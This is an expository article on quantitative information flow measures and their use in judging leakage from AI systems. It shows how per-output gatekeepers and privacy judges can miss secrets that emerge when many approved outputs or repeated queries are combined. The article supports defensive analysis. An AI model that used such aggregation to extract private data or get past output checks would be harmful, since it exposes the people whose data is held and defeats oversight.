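# Quantitative information flow and the information that many AI outputs reveal together

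## Secrets, outputs and why a yes-or-no rule is not enough

Quantitative information flow is the part of computer security that measures how much a system's visible outputs help an outsider work out a secret. It is usually applied to password checkers, encryption software and anonymity protocols, which handle secret data and produce outputs that other people can observe. AI systems do the same. Several safety designs use a gatekeeper that approves or blocks each of an AI system's outputs before release. If the gatekeeper judges each output separately, a person who keeps all the approved outputs can still compare them and may learn something that no single output reveals.

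*Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis V1* (2024), from the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), proposed that people and frontier AI systems together build a "gatekeeper", which ARIA described as a targeted AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the wider family of designs, which combine a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that supplies a checkable proof that the system meets the specification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis V2* reports that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely, and the programme has since turned to societal resilience instead.

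Simpler yes-or-no checks are still common. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) defines a guardrail as a machine that stands between a language model and a computer, takes one program and one input, and decides whether the program may run. Privacy tests for language models, as described in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026), work similarly. An automated judge searches the text of an output for the secret, whether it is stated word for word, paraphrased or directly implied. If the judge finds nothing, the test records no leak.

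### A checker with four possible passwords

A small example shows what such a search misses. Suppose an account's password is A, B, C or D. The password is the secret, the value an attacker wants to learn. The attacker may submit a guess, and the system answers "access granted" or "access denied". A query is one such request and the output it returns.

The prior is the list of probabilities that the attacker assigns to the secret's possible values before the first query. An attacker with no information about the account gives each of the four passwords a probability of 1/4. Real priors are rarely so even. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues point out in *An axiomatization of information flow measures* (2019) that the prior matters more than the form of the secret. Short passwords are weak because each has a high probability of being someone's choice. Putting a thousand zeros in front of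 every password would lengthen them without making them safer.

The channel is a table that gives, for each value of the secret, the probability of each output. For the query "A" it looks like this:

| Password | "access granted" | "access denied" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 |

Every row adds up to 1 because the system always gives some answer. A guess of B has its own table, with the 1 under "access granted" in the second row. The theory normally assumes that the attacker knows the table but not the secret. This assumption is cautious in general and clearly true for a password checker.

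Now the attacker guesses A and the system answers "access denied". Bayes' rule gives the probabilities he should hold afterwards. For each value $x$ of the secret and an observed output $y$,

$$P(x \mid y) = \frac{P(x)\,P(y \mid x)}{\sum_{x'} P(x')\,P(y \mid x')}$$

To update the probabilities, we multiply the prior probability of each value by the entry in its row under the observed output, then divide each product by their total so that the results add up to 1. The product is 1/4 × 0 = 0 for A and 1/4 × 1 = 1/4 for each of B, C and D. The total is 3/4, so the new probabilities, called the posterior, are 0 for A and 1/3 for each of the others.

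The posterior after one query becomes the prior for the next. If the attacker now tries B and fails, C and D each have probability 1/2. If he then tries C and fails, the password is D. He has received three identical outputs, and a gatekeeper that searched any of them for a password would find none, but together with his guesses they determine the password.

How much an attacker learns from an output depends on his prior as well as on the channel. In *Belief in Information Flow*, Clarkson, Myers and Schneider imagine an attacker choosing among three possible passwords. A usually reliable informant has told him it is A, so he gives A a probability of 98% and B and C 1% each. The password is actually C. The attacker tries A, fails, and by Bayes' rule moves to 50% for B and 50% for C. He is now much closer to the truth but much less certain. Measuring only the fall in his uncertainty would therefore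 miss the leak, so Clarkson and colleagues instead measure how accurate his beliefs become. Much of the theory avoids the difficulty by assuming that the prior correctly describes how the secret was generated.

The password checker is deterministic: each row of its table holds a single 1. A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so the same secret and the same query can produce different outputs, and the rows hold fractions. Alvim and colleagues work through a channel of this kind, with three equally likely secrets (x1, x2 and x3) and four outputs (y1 to y4). Bayes' rule gives the attacker these probabilities after each output:

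| Output | How often it appears | Probability of x1 afterwards | Probability of x2 afterwards | Probability of x3 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| y2 | 5/18 | 0 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| y3 | 5/36 | 0 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| y4 | 1/12 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Output y4 appears one time in twelve and reveals the secret completely, because only x2 can produce it. Output y1 appears half the time and leaves the attacker with a probability of 2/3 for x1 and 1/3 for x3. Outputs y2 and y3 have exactly the same effect as each other. After either one, x2 has a probability of 3/5 and x3 has 2/5, because x1 never produces them and x2 is one and a half times as likely as x3 to produce each. The wording of an output is a poor guide to what it discloses, because different texts can be equally informative and the same text can disclose something new each time, as with the three refusals.

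For a language model, the full table would need a column for every text the model might produce, which is too many to write out, but an attacker can estimate the part he needs. In the procedure of Fairoze and colleagues, he first queries the public model many times with secrets he has inserted, and records which kinds of output go with which secret. He then queries the system that holds the real secret and picks the value of the secret that makes the system's answers most probable.

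### Noninterference

The oldest way to rule out such inferences is noninterference, a policy that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer formulated in 1982. It requires that the secret have no effect on what an outsider can observe. *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (2011) defines this for a deterministic program $M$ with a secret input $h$ and a public input $\ell$ as $M(h,\ell) = M(h',\ell)$ for any two secrets $h$ and $h'$. All the rows of the channel must therefore be the same. If $P(y \mid x)$ has the same value for every $x$, it cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction in Bayes' rule, so the posterior equals the prior and the attacker learns nothing, whatever he believed at the start.

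For systems with randomness, the rows must match in their probabilities, not just in which outputs are possible. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, illustrate this with a program that sometimes prints a four-digit PIN and sometimes prints a random number between 0 and 9999. Any PIN could lead to any printed number, so the program would pass a check that considers only which outputs are possible. But if a fair coin decides between the two cases, the printed number is the PIN with a probability of just over one half, compared with one in 10,000 for a blind guess.

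The password checker fails noninterference because, for the query "A", the first row of its table differs from the other three. No redesign can fix this, since a checker that gave the same answer to right and wrong passwords would be useless. Askarov and Sabelfeld, in *Tight Enforcement of Information-Release Policies for Dynamic Languages*, note that noninterference would also forbid a program that publishes an average salary. It even forbids sending an encrypted message over a public line, because the encrypted text depends on the original. AI assistants have this problem more acutely, since people give them private data so that the answers will depend on it. For example, an assistant could not tell a colleague which afternoon its user is free if its replies were not allowed to depend on the user's calendar.

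Verifying the rule is hard too. Sabelfeld and Myers stress that confidentiality is a property of all of a program's possible runs, so a single run cannot settle it (computer scientists now call such requirements hyperproperties). A gatekeeper that sees only "access denied" cannot tell whether a different password would have produced a different answer. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies a gatekeeper with access to a program's code and unlimited time. It must enforce a rule very close to noninterference: the program's published report must be the same whichever of two secret memos it received. He proves that no procedure can confirm every program that obeys the rule without also passing some that break it, and that no procedure can confirm every violation either. Two reports that agree so far may differ in the next line, and the only leak may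 be that one report ends early, which no finite wait can distinguish from a slow program. These are worst-case results about programs with no time limit. In Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs, the obstacle proved to be a problem of adversarial programs rather than typical ones. Noninterference would be too strict for most useful systems even if checking it were easy.

The usual remedy is to forbid all flow of secret information except through an approved release mechanism, such as the checker's "granted" or "denied". Clarkson and colleagues object that this goes to the other extreme, because it places no limit on how much information passes through the approved mechanism. In the four-password account, each answer is a permitted release, and three answers can reveal the whole secret. Clarkson and colleagues instead propose numerical limits, such as "at most k bits leak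 per execution of the program". This is the basic idea of quantitative information flow. It requires a unit of measurement, and it leaves open how much can leak over a hundred executions.

### Bits

The unit of information is the bit. The base-2 logarithm of a number is how many times you double 1 to reach it, so log₂ 4 = 2 and log₂ 8 = 3. A secret with $n$ equally likely values holds log₂ $n$ bits, and an attacker who gains one bit has halved the number of values left to consider. A uniformly random four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so it holds about 13.3 bits, or 3.32 bits per digit.

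The password with four equally likely values holds 2 bits of information. After the first "access denied", three values remain, or 1.58 bits; after the second, two remain, or 1 bit; after the third, only one remains, or 0 bits. The same reply therefore reveals 0.42 bits the first time, 0.58 the second and 1 the third. A first failed guess at the PIN reveals far less, about 0.00014 bits, because it leaves 9,999 of the 10,000 values. Clark, Hunt and Malacaria (2001) write that a failed attempt "(marginally) narrows the space" the attacker must search. Few people would call a cash machine insecure because of this. Sabelfeld and Myers suggest treating a program that compares one guess with a PIN as secure if the chance of a leak, here 1 in 10,000, is below a threshold chosen beforehand. But these small leaks add up over repeated guesses, and *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) warns that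 an attacker with enough attempts can obtain the whole password.

Aarhus University's lecture slides *Quantitative security* (2025) list two sanity checks for any measure of leakage. It should be zero when noninterference holds, and its other values should be in proportion to the actual danger. The first check is easy to pass. *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* shows for five different definitions that leakage is zero exactly when the program satisfies noninterference, provided the prior rules out no value of the secret. The yes-or-no rule is therefore the special case in which the leakage limit is zero. Definitions differ on the second check. Counting the remaining values works only while they are equally likely, and when they are not, two reasonable measures can rank the same pair of programs in opposite orders. One of these measures, min-entropy leakage, compares the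 attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try before and after seeing the output.

### What an AI system may have to keep secret

In the theory, a secret can be anything that has a known set of possible values and a prior. In AI systems, at least three different kinds of things can be the secret.

A language model's context is the text it receives with a request: instructions, documents, earlier messages and stored notes about the user. Fairoze and colleagues mention calendars, credentials, health records and financial data as information it can contain. The secret might be a PIN in the model's instructions that an outsider tries to recover from its replies.

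Developers train language models on large collections of text that include personal details such as people's addresses, and medical models may have learned from patient records. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) describes how a model can memorise such material and reproduce it after deployment. The secret is then stored in the model itself, and the user who extracts it may have no connection with the person it concerns.

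Some knowledge is dangerous in the wrong hands, whatever its source. Dalrymple and colleagues cite the ability to give instructions for building biological weapons. The AI company Anthropic counts this ability among the early signs of dangerous capability in its scale of safety levels. Here the secret is the correct answer to a question that the system should not help anyone answer, and the prior is what the person asking already believes about that answer.

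## Min-entropy leakage: the chance of guessing right in one try

An attacker who wants a PIN, a patient's diagnosis or the answer to a dangerous question will at some point have to guess. Geoffrey Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, proposed measuring leakage by how much a system's output improves that guess. He defined the vulnerability of a secret as the probability that an ideal attacker guesses it correctly in one try. Before any output appears, the best guess is the value with the highest prior probability, so the vulnerability is

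$$V(X) = \max_{x} P(x)$$

After seeing an output, the attacker guesses the value with the highest posterior probability. Some outputs help him more than others, so Smith averages over the outputs, giving each a weight equal to its probability:

$$V(X \mid Y) = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\max_{x} P(x \mid y) = \sum_{y} \max_{x} P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is easier to calculate. We multiply each row of the channel by the prior probability of its secret, take the largest entry in each column and add these entries up. Min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the vulnerability after the output divided by the vulnerability before it:

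$$\text{min-entropy leakage} = \log_2 \frac{V(X \mid Y)}{V(X)}$$

The name comes from min-entropy, log₂ (1/V), which converts a vulnerability into bits. The leakage is the amount by which the output reduces it.

For the four-password account, the vulnerability before the query "A" is 1/4. The largest product in the "access granted" column is 1/4, for password A. The largest in the "access denied" column is also 1/4, for each of the other three passwords. The vulnerability after the query is the sum of these two products, 1/2. The query doubles the attacker's chance of guessing right, so it leaks 1 bit.

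For a deterministic system whose secrets are equally likely, Smith proves that the leakage is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. He applies this to a two-candidate election in which everyone votes at random. With six voters, there are 64 possible combinations of votes and seven possible tallies. Publishing the tally raises the chance of guessing all six votes correctly from 1/64 to 7/64, a leakage of about 2.8 bits.

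### Mutual information

When Smith wrote, most researchers measured leakage with mutual information, which comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. It starts from the entropy of the secret:

$$H(X) = \sum_{x} P(x) \log_2 \frac{1}{P(x)}$$

Entropy takes account of every possible value, whereas vulnerability depends only on the most probable one. Mutual information is the average amount by which an output reduces the entropy:

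$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - \sum_{y} P(y)\,H(X \mid Y = y)$$

For the query "A", the entropy starts at 2 bits. The attacker learns the password a quarter of the time, which leaves no entropy, and 1.58 bits remain the other three-quarters of the time. On average, 1.19 bits remain, so the mutual information is 0.81 bits.

If all $n$ values of a secret are equally likely, entropy and min-entropy are both log₂ $n$. When the prior is uneven, they can differ greatly. Suppose half of all accounts keep the same factory password and the rest have random 100-bit passwords. The entropy of a password is then 51 bits, but the min-entropy is only 1 bit, because an attacker who tries the factory password has a 50% chance of getting in.

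### Smith's two programs

The two measures disagree even in Smith's main example, where all secrets are equally likely. The secret is a 16-bit number, so it has 65,536 possible values. Program A prints the secret if it is a multiple of 8 and otherwise prints 1. Program B prints only the last three bits of the secret.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible outputs | 8,193 | 8 |
| Mutual information | 2.17 bits | 3 bits |
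| Chance of a correct guess afterwards | 12.5% | 0.012% |
| Min-entropy leakage | 13 bits | 3 bits |

One in eight secrets is a multiple of 8. Program A reveals all 16 bits of these secrets, which contributes 2 bits to the average. The other seven-eighths of the time, the attacker learns only that the secret is not a multiple of 8, which is 0.19 bits of information and adds 0.17 to the average. The total of 2.17 bits matches neither case and is smaller than Program B's 3 bits, yet Program A gives the attacker about a thousand times the chance of guessing the secret in one try. A language model that nearly always refuses a request but sometimes prints the stored address would leak information in the same way as Program A.

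Researchers had hoped to turn entropy into a guarantee with Fano's inequality, a classic result that gives a minimum for the attacker's chance of error:

$$P(\text{error}) \ge \frac{H(X \mid Y) - 1}{\log_2(|\mathcal{X}| - 1)}$$

Here $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of possible secrets. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 80% for Program A and 75% for Program B. The true rates are 87.5% and 99.99%. The bound for Program B is very weak, and it is lower than the bound for Program A even though Program B's true error rate is higher. Smith points out that the bound cannot be improved in general, because programs like A but with longer secrets come close to it.

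### The case for mutual information

Mutual information has mathematical properties that min-entropy leakage lacks. One is the chain rule, which says that the information in two outputs equals the information in the first plus the average further information in the second:

$$I(X; Y_1, Y_2) = I(X; Y_1) + I(X; Y_2 \mid Y_1)$$

Suppose a password is equally likely to be A, B, C or D, so it holds 2 bits. If an attacker tries A, B and C in turn and stops when one works, the three steps reveal 0.81, 0.69 and 0.50 bits of Shannon information on average, which add up to 2 bits. Averaging min-entropy leakage over the steps in the same way gives 1, 0.75 and 0.5 bits, a total of 2.25 bits, which is more than the password holds.

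*Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability Measures of Information Flow* (Malacaria, 2011) cites a theorem by Nakamura that makes this property a reason to prefer Shannon's measure. The theorem covers measures that depend continuously on the probabilities of what an attacker may observe. It requires that the values of independent observations add up, and that the value of two overlapping observations together is at most the sum of their separate values minus the value of what they have in common. Shannon entropy is the only measure that meets these conditions, apart from the choice of unit.

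Entropy is also the average number of bits that the best possible code needs to transmit the secret, and it gives a lower bound on the average number of guesses an attacker needs. If $H$ bits of entropy remain and $H$ is at least 2, that average is at least $2^{H-2} + 1$. For Program B this bound is 2,049, and the true average is about 4,100. For Program A the true average is about 25,100, because the attacker usually has to search through 57,344 candidates. If the number of guesses is what matters, Program B is more dangerous, and mutual information ranks the two programs correctly.

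Mutual information can also include information that doesn't improve a first guess. Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2009), in *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks*, compare two channels with three equally likely secrets. Both allow a correct first guess two-thirds of the time, so both have a min-entropy leakage of 1 bit. In the first channel, the two less likely values remain equally probable after any output, while in the second, every output rules out one of them. The mutual information is 0.33 bits for the first channel and 0.67 bits for the second. Braun and colleagues use this example against Shannon's measure, since an attacker with one guess does equally well on both channels. But with two guesses, the attacker succeeds five-sixths of the time on the first channel and always on the second.

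Smith answers the argument from guess counts by saying that the average is probably not the main concern. Program A may require 25,100 guesses on average, but an attacker's first guess is right one time in eight. This is usually the more serious security failure, because many systems block an attacker after a few wrong guesses.

Malacaria makes a different objection, that Smith's comparison depends on the prior. Suppose the secret is never a multiple of 8 and its other 57,344 values are equally likely. Program A then always prints 1 and leaks nothing, while Program B leaks 2.8 bits by either measure. Malacaria concedes that such a prior may look pathological but argues that an analysis of code should not depend on something outside the code. He also proves that the choice of measure often makes no difference. One deterministic program is more revealing than another if it separates every pair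 of secrets that the other separates. The more revealing program scores at least as high on both mutual information and min-entropy leakage under every prior, and the converse holds. A program that prints the last five bits of a number is therefore worse than Program B on either measure. The ranking of Programs A and B can change because each separates some secrets that the other does not.

This theorem narrows the dispute but doesn't settle it. It is a good reason not to rank programs by a single prior when nobody knows how the secret arises. But the designers of a system that generates random keys know the prior, so Smith's comparison is the relevant one for them. Boreale and Pampaloni call the choice between the two measures a "long standing debate" in *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*. The course slides from Aarhus University now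 call min-entropy the consensus definition. They also quote Shannon's 1956 warning, given as other fields rushed to adopt his theory, that it was "certainly no panacea".

### What one guess leaves out

Min-entropy leakage also has weaknesses, and Smith describes several. His Program C prints everything except the last three bits of the secret, so the attacker can always narrow it down to eight values. Its leakage is 13 bits, practically the same as Program A's. With three guesses, though, the attacker succeeds 37.5% of the time against Program C and still only about 12.5% against Program A. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, Program A may be worse, because the attacker can tell from its output whether he knows the secret and can refrain from guessing when he does not. Smith defends measuring a single guess on the grounds that $m$ guesses succeed with a probability of at most $m$ times the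 vulnerability, so a secret that is very hard to guess in one try is still hard to guess in ten.

The ratio in the definition can also mislead, because the leakage is 1 bit whether the attacker's chance rises from 1 in 65,536 to 2 in 65,536 or from 50% to 100%. Braun and colleagues therefore propose subtracting the two vulnerabilities instead of dividing them. The difference is about 0.0015 percentage points in the first case and 50 points in the second. Boreale and Pampaloni note that cryptographers already use this difference and call it "advantage".

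Both versions miss information that leaves the best guess unchanged. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain illness, and an assistant handling their records gives a particular reply to every request about a patient who has it and to one-sixth of requests about patients who do not. An outsider who receives this reply should raise the probability of illness from 10% to 40%. His best guess is still "not ill", as it is after every other reply, so he is right 90% of the time whether or not he sees the replies. Min-entropy leakage is therefore zero, although the mutual information is 0.23 bits and an insurer would find the reply useful. This means that in systems with randomness, such as most language models, zero min-entropy leakage does not guarantee noninterference. Gain functions are one way to fix this, because they let the analyst specify how much each guess is worth to the attacker.

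Smith also assumes that everyone knows the correct prior. Real attackers often rely on hearsay. In Clarkson and colleagues' example, an informant gives the attacker the wrong password. Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone proposed a version of min-entropy leakage for attackers whose side information comes from social networks, forums and blogs and may be inaccurate, misleading or out of date.

Finally, vulnerability after the output is an average. An assistant might hold a random 16-bit access code, print it in one reply out of 10,000, and otherwise give a standard refusal. The mutual information is then only 0.0016 bits. Min-entropy leakage is much higher, at 2.9 bits, but still slightly lower than for Program B, which never reveals more than three bits of the secret. Someone who saw only the 2.9-bit figure could not tell that the assistant sometimes discloses the entire code.

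### Scoring each output separately

Pointwise measures avoid this problem by giving each output its own score. Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, in *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics*, contrast them with global measures, such as mutual information and min-entropy leakage, which assign one number to the whole system. The best-known pointwise measure comes from Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*. It is the logarithm of the largest factor by which a given output can improve an attacker's chance of guessing any feature of the secret. This turns out to have a simple formula:

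$$\ell(y) = \log_2 \max_{x} \frac{P(x \mid y)}{P(x)}$$

We compare each value's probability before and after the output and keep the largest increase. *Context-aware Privacy Bounds for Linear Queries* (2026) obtains the same quantity from gain functions, as the largest possible ratio of an attacker's expected gain after the output to the expected gain before it.

In the three-secret channel of Alvim and colleagues, output y1 doubles the probability of x1, so it scores 1 bit. Outputs y2 and y3 raise the probability of x2 from 1/3 to 3/5 and score 0.85 bits each. Output y4 identifies x2 with certainty and scores 1.58 bits, the whole secret. The channel's min-entropy leakage is 1 bit, and y4 has little weight in that figure because it appears only one time in twelve. For the assistant with the access code, a refusal scores 0 bits and a reply containing the code scores 16. The reply that raises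 the probability of illness from 10% to 40% scores 2 bits, although the min-entropy leakage is zero.

The strictest way to use these scores is to set a limit that no output may exceed, as *Extremal Mechanisms for Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) does. A password checker cannot meet such a limit because, for a random four-digit PIN, "access denied" scores almost nothing but "access granted" scores the full 13.3 bits. Smith had raised the same problem with an earlier worst-output measure by Köpf and Basin, under which a password checker scored as badly as a program that prints the password.

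Saeidian and colleagues instead treat leakage as a random quantity, because it depends on which output appears, and allow guarantees about its distribution. A designer could require that the chance of an output leaking more than 0.01 bits be at most 1 in 10,000. The PIN checker would meet this requirement against an attacker with no prior knowledge of the PIN. The assistant that prints its access code once in 10,000 replies would also meet it, so the designer must still decide how many complete disclosures are acceptable.

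A high score does not always mean that the attacker has moved closer to the truth. In an example from Taylor and colleagues, a secret has three possible values, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The output names the right value 60% of the time and each wrong value 20% of the time. If it names the least likely value, that value's probability rises from 10% to 25%, which scores 1.32 bits even if the output is wrong. Learning for certain that the secret is the most likely value would score only 0.74 bits.

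A gatekeeper could apply a pointwise limit to each reply before releasing it, but only if it knew how likely that reply would have been for every other value of the secret.

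## Capacity: a limit that holds for every attacker

Most measures of leakage depend on what the attacker believes before the first output and what the attacker would count as success, and a designer rarely knows either. Someone who reads an assistant's replies may want a whole password, the first half of it, or any one of a thousand customers' passwords. The capacity of a system is the most it can leak to any attacker, and a rough limit on it requires only a count of the possible outputs.

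### Gain functions

*Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) describes an attacker's goal with a gain function, a table with a row for each guess $w$ and a column for each value $x$ of the secret. The entry $g(w,x)$ is what the guess is worth to the attacker when the secret is $x$, from 0 for a worthless guess to 1 for an ideal one. A guess can be a value of the secret, a partial description such as "the first digit is 7", or a list of ten PINs to try.

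The attacker chooses the guess with the highest expected gain, which takes the place of vulnerability. Before and after the output, it is

$$V_g(X) = \max_{w} \sum_{x} P(x)\,g(w,x)$$

$$V_g(X \mid Y) = \sum_{y} \max_{w} \sum_{x} P(x)\,P(y \mid x)\,g(w,x)$$

G-leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the second quantity divided by the first. If guessing the exact secret scores 1 and any other guess scores 0, g-leakage equals min-entropy leakage.

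Suppose a system prints the first two digits of a random four-digit PIN. Five attackers with different aims would benefit as follows:

| What the attacker wants | Chance before | Chance after | g-leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact PIN in one try | 0.01% | 1% | 6.64 bits |
| The exact PIN in ten tries | 0.1% | 10% | 6.64 bits |
| A number within 50 of the PIN | 1.01% | 100% | 6.63 bits |
| The first digit | 10% | 100% | 3.32 bits |
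| The last digit | 10% | 10% | 0 bits |

A close but wrong guess is useless at a cash machine, but it would be useful if the secret were a salary. An attacker who sees that the first two digits are "73" can guess 7350, which is within 50 of every number from 7300 to 7399.

A gain function can also make some correct guesses worth more than others. In *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2014) use the example of a cancer test that is positive for 90% of people with the disease and 7% of people without it. If one person in 125 has cancer, a positive result raises the probability only to about 9%. The best guess is "no cancer" whatever the result, so the min-entropy leakage is zero. If a correct guess of "cancer" is instead worth 1 and a correct guess of "no cancer" is worth 1/124, either guess has an expected gain of 1/125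 before the test. After the test, the attacker's best strategy is to guess what the result indicates, which raises the expected gain to (0.90 + 0.93)/125. The g-leakage is therefore log₂ 1.83, or 0.87 bits.

### The sum of the column maxima

The min-capacity of a channel is the largest min-entropy leakage it can have under any prior. A uniform prior always attains this maximum, so we don't have to search through the others. If the secret has $n$ equally likely values, its vulnerability is $1/n$ before the output and $\sum_y \max_x \frac{1}{n} P(y \mid x)$ afterwards. When we divide the second by the first, the factor $1/n$ cancels and leaves the sum of the largest entry in each column of the channel matrix.

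No other prior gives a higher ratio. Suppose the most probable secret has probability $p$, so the vulnerability before the output is $p$. In each column, the product $P(x)P(y \mid x)$ is at most $p$ times the column's largest entry. The vulnerability after the output is therefore at most $p$ times the sum of these entries, and the ratio is at most the sum itself. This gives the formula

$$\text{min-capacity} = \log_2 \sum_{y} \max_{x} P(y \mid x)$$

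In a deterministic system, every possible output has a 1 in its column because some secret always produces it, so the column maximums add up to the number of possible outputs. Smith's result for equally likely secrets therefore becomes a limit for all priors. In a system with randomness, no entry can exceed 1, so the min-capacity is at most the logarithm of the number of outputs. A password checker has two outputs, so it can leak at most 1 bit per query, regardless of how long the passwords are or how badly people choose them.

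Randomness can bring the min-capacity well below the limit given by counting outputs. Alvim and colleagues describe a system that holds a random 10-bit password for each of 1,000 users. It picks a user at random and prints that user's number and password. The 1,024,000 possible outputs give a limit of about 20 bits. But no output has a probability above 1/1,000, because the system must first pick the user it names. The column maxima add up to 1,024, so the min-capacity is 10 bits.

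### Why the limit covers other attackers

The definition of min-capacity considers only attackers who want the exact secret in one try. The 2012 paper nevertheless proves that the limit covers the others too. For every prior and every gain function without negative entries, g-leakage is at most the min-capacity. Alvim and colleagues call this the Miracle Theorem, but the proof is short. Let $M_y$ be the largest entry in column $y$. Then

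$$\sum_{y} \max_{w} \sum_{x} P(x)\,P(y \mid x)\,g(w,x) \;\le\; \sum_{y} M_y \max_{w} \sum_{x} P(x)\,g(w,x) = \Big(\sum_{y} M_y\Big) V_g(X)$$

The left-hand side is the attacker's expected gain after the output. Replacing each $P(y \mid x)$ with $M_y$ cannot make it smaller, because the probabilities and gains are all nonnegative. Since $M_y$ is the same for every secret, we can move it outside the inner sum, which leaves the expected gain before the output. The output therefore multiplies the attacker's expected gain by at most the sum of the column maxima.

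The system that prints two digits of a PIN has 100 possible outputs and a min-capacity of 6.64 bits, and the leakage for each of the five attackers in the table is no greater than that. In the system with 1,000 passwords, the leakage is exactly 10 bits both for an attacker who would accept any user's password and for one who needs all 1,000. The first attacker's chance of success rises from 1/1,024 to 1, and the second's rises from $2^{-10000}$ to $2^{-9990}$.

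Alvim and colleagues also show that for any prior that gives every secret a nonzero probability, there is a gain function that reaches the limit. This function gives a correct guess more value when the secret is less probable, as in the cancer test. A designer who wants a lower limit must therefore assume something about the attacker's aims or prior knowledge. For example, Smith's Program A has a min-capacity of 13 bits but leaks nothing under Malacaria's prior, which rules out multiples of 8.

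The limit even applies to secrets that the system does not handle. Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, imagined someone who knows that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. For this person, a table of average heights in Lithuania reveals Turing's height. Alvim and colleagues prove that such indirect leakage is at most the min-capacity of the channel that produced the output, however the two secrets are correlated. If an assistant's answer about one customer is a plain "yes" or "no", it can at most double anyone's chance of guessing a secret about another customer.

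### Differences and losses

The theorem limits a ratio, so it has the weakness that led Braun and colleagues to subtract vulnerabilities instead of dividing them. The same 10 bits make no practical difference to an attacker who wants all 1,000 passwords but guarantee success for one who wants any of them. To find how likely an attack is to succeed, a designer has to multiply the attacker's initial chance by the largest factor the capacity allows. The limit on leakage holds for every prior, but the chance of a correct guess depends on how guessable the secret was initially.

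Additive leakage is the difference between the expected gains before and after the output. Min-capacity does not limit it in the same way, because multiplying every gain by 1,000 multiplies the difference by 1,000 but leaves the ratio unchanged. Alvim and colleagues therefore study separate capacities for additive leakage, using gain functions in which the entries for any one guess differ by at most 1. If the prior is known, the largest additive leakage for these functions is easy to compute. It is the average distance between the prior and the posterior, where distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. For the cancer test, this average is 0.013 when one person in 125 has the disease and 0.415 when half of them do, although the min-capacity is 0.87 bits in both cases.

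If the prior is unknown, the calculation can be much harder. For an attacker who must guess the exact secret, the worst prior is uniform over some subset of the possible values, but $n$ values have $2^n - 1$ such subsets. Alvim and colleagues prove that deciding whether the largest difference reaches a given threshold is NP-complete, which puts it in a large class of problems for which nobody has found an efficient general method.

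If gains can be negative, g-leakage can exceed the min-capacity. Suppose a system reports the result of a fair coin toss correctly 51% of the time, and the result is the secret. The column maxima add up to 1.02, so the min-capacity is only 0.029 bits. An attacker can bet on the result, winning £100 if he is right and losing £99 if he is wrong. His expected profit is 50p without the report and £2.49 with it. This is almost a fivefold increase, which corresponds to a g-leakage of 2.3 bits. The proof fails here because replacing a channel entry with a larger one can reduce the expected gain when some gains are negative.

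If a wrong guess costs £101 instead, a bet loses money on average without the report and makes money with it. Alvim and colleagues, in their axiomatic study, call a ratio between a negative and a positive quantity "mathematically meaningless". They also describe an attacker who can stake any whole number on one of two secrets. His expected gain is zero if the secrets are equally likely and infinite if the odds are even slightly uneven. They therefore exclude gain functions whose best expected gain can be negative or infinite. The theorem still fails under this restriction, because the bet with a £99 loss satisfies it.

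The theorem applies again if we add a constant to every entry so that none is negative. With £99 added, a correct guess is worth £199 and a wrong one nothing. The expected gain rises from £99.50 to £101.49, a factor of exactly 1.02. The increase is £1.99 with or without the added constant. A designer who knows the stakes can therefore use min-capacity to calculate an upper limit on an attacker's extra profit.

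### Maximal leakage and Shannon capacity

Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, reached the same formula by considering attackers who want something related to the secret in a way the designer does not know. For example, some remote-login programs send each keystroke as soon as the user types it. An eavesdropper on a wireless network wants the password but can observe only the packet timing, which depends on the keystroke timing. Issa and colleagues define maximal leakage as the logarithm of the largest factor by which an output can raise the probability of guessing any such quantity, even one linked to the secret partly by chance.

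They prove that this factor is the sum of the column maxima, with each maximum taken only over secrets that have nonzero probability. Maximal leakage therefore equals min-capacity unless the prior rules out some secret.

The cancer test shows why the two questions lead to the same calculation. Suppose one of 125 patients has cancer, and an attacker knows which one. He sees an anonymous test result and wants to name the patient it belongs to. Without the result, his chance of being right is 1/125. With it, he names the patient with cancer if the result is positive and any other patient if it is negative. His chance is now (0.90 + 0.93)/125, the figure we got earlier by making "no cancer" worth 1/124.

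Issa and colleagues also show that maximal leakage stays the same if the attacker waits to see the output before choosing what to guess, needs only an approximate answer, gets several guesses or uses a gain function. In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions*, Kurri, Sankar and Kosut (2024) consider gains that depend on the attacker's probability of guessing correctly. Maximal leakage is also an upper limit for their broader family of measures.

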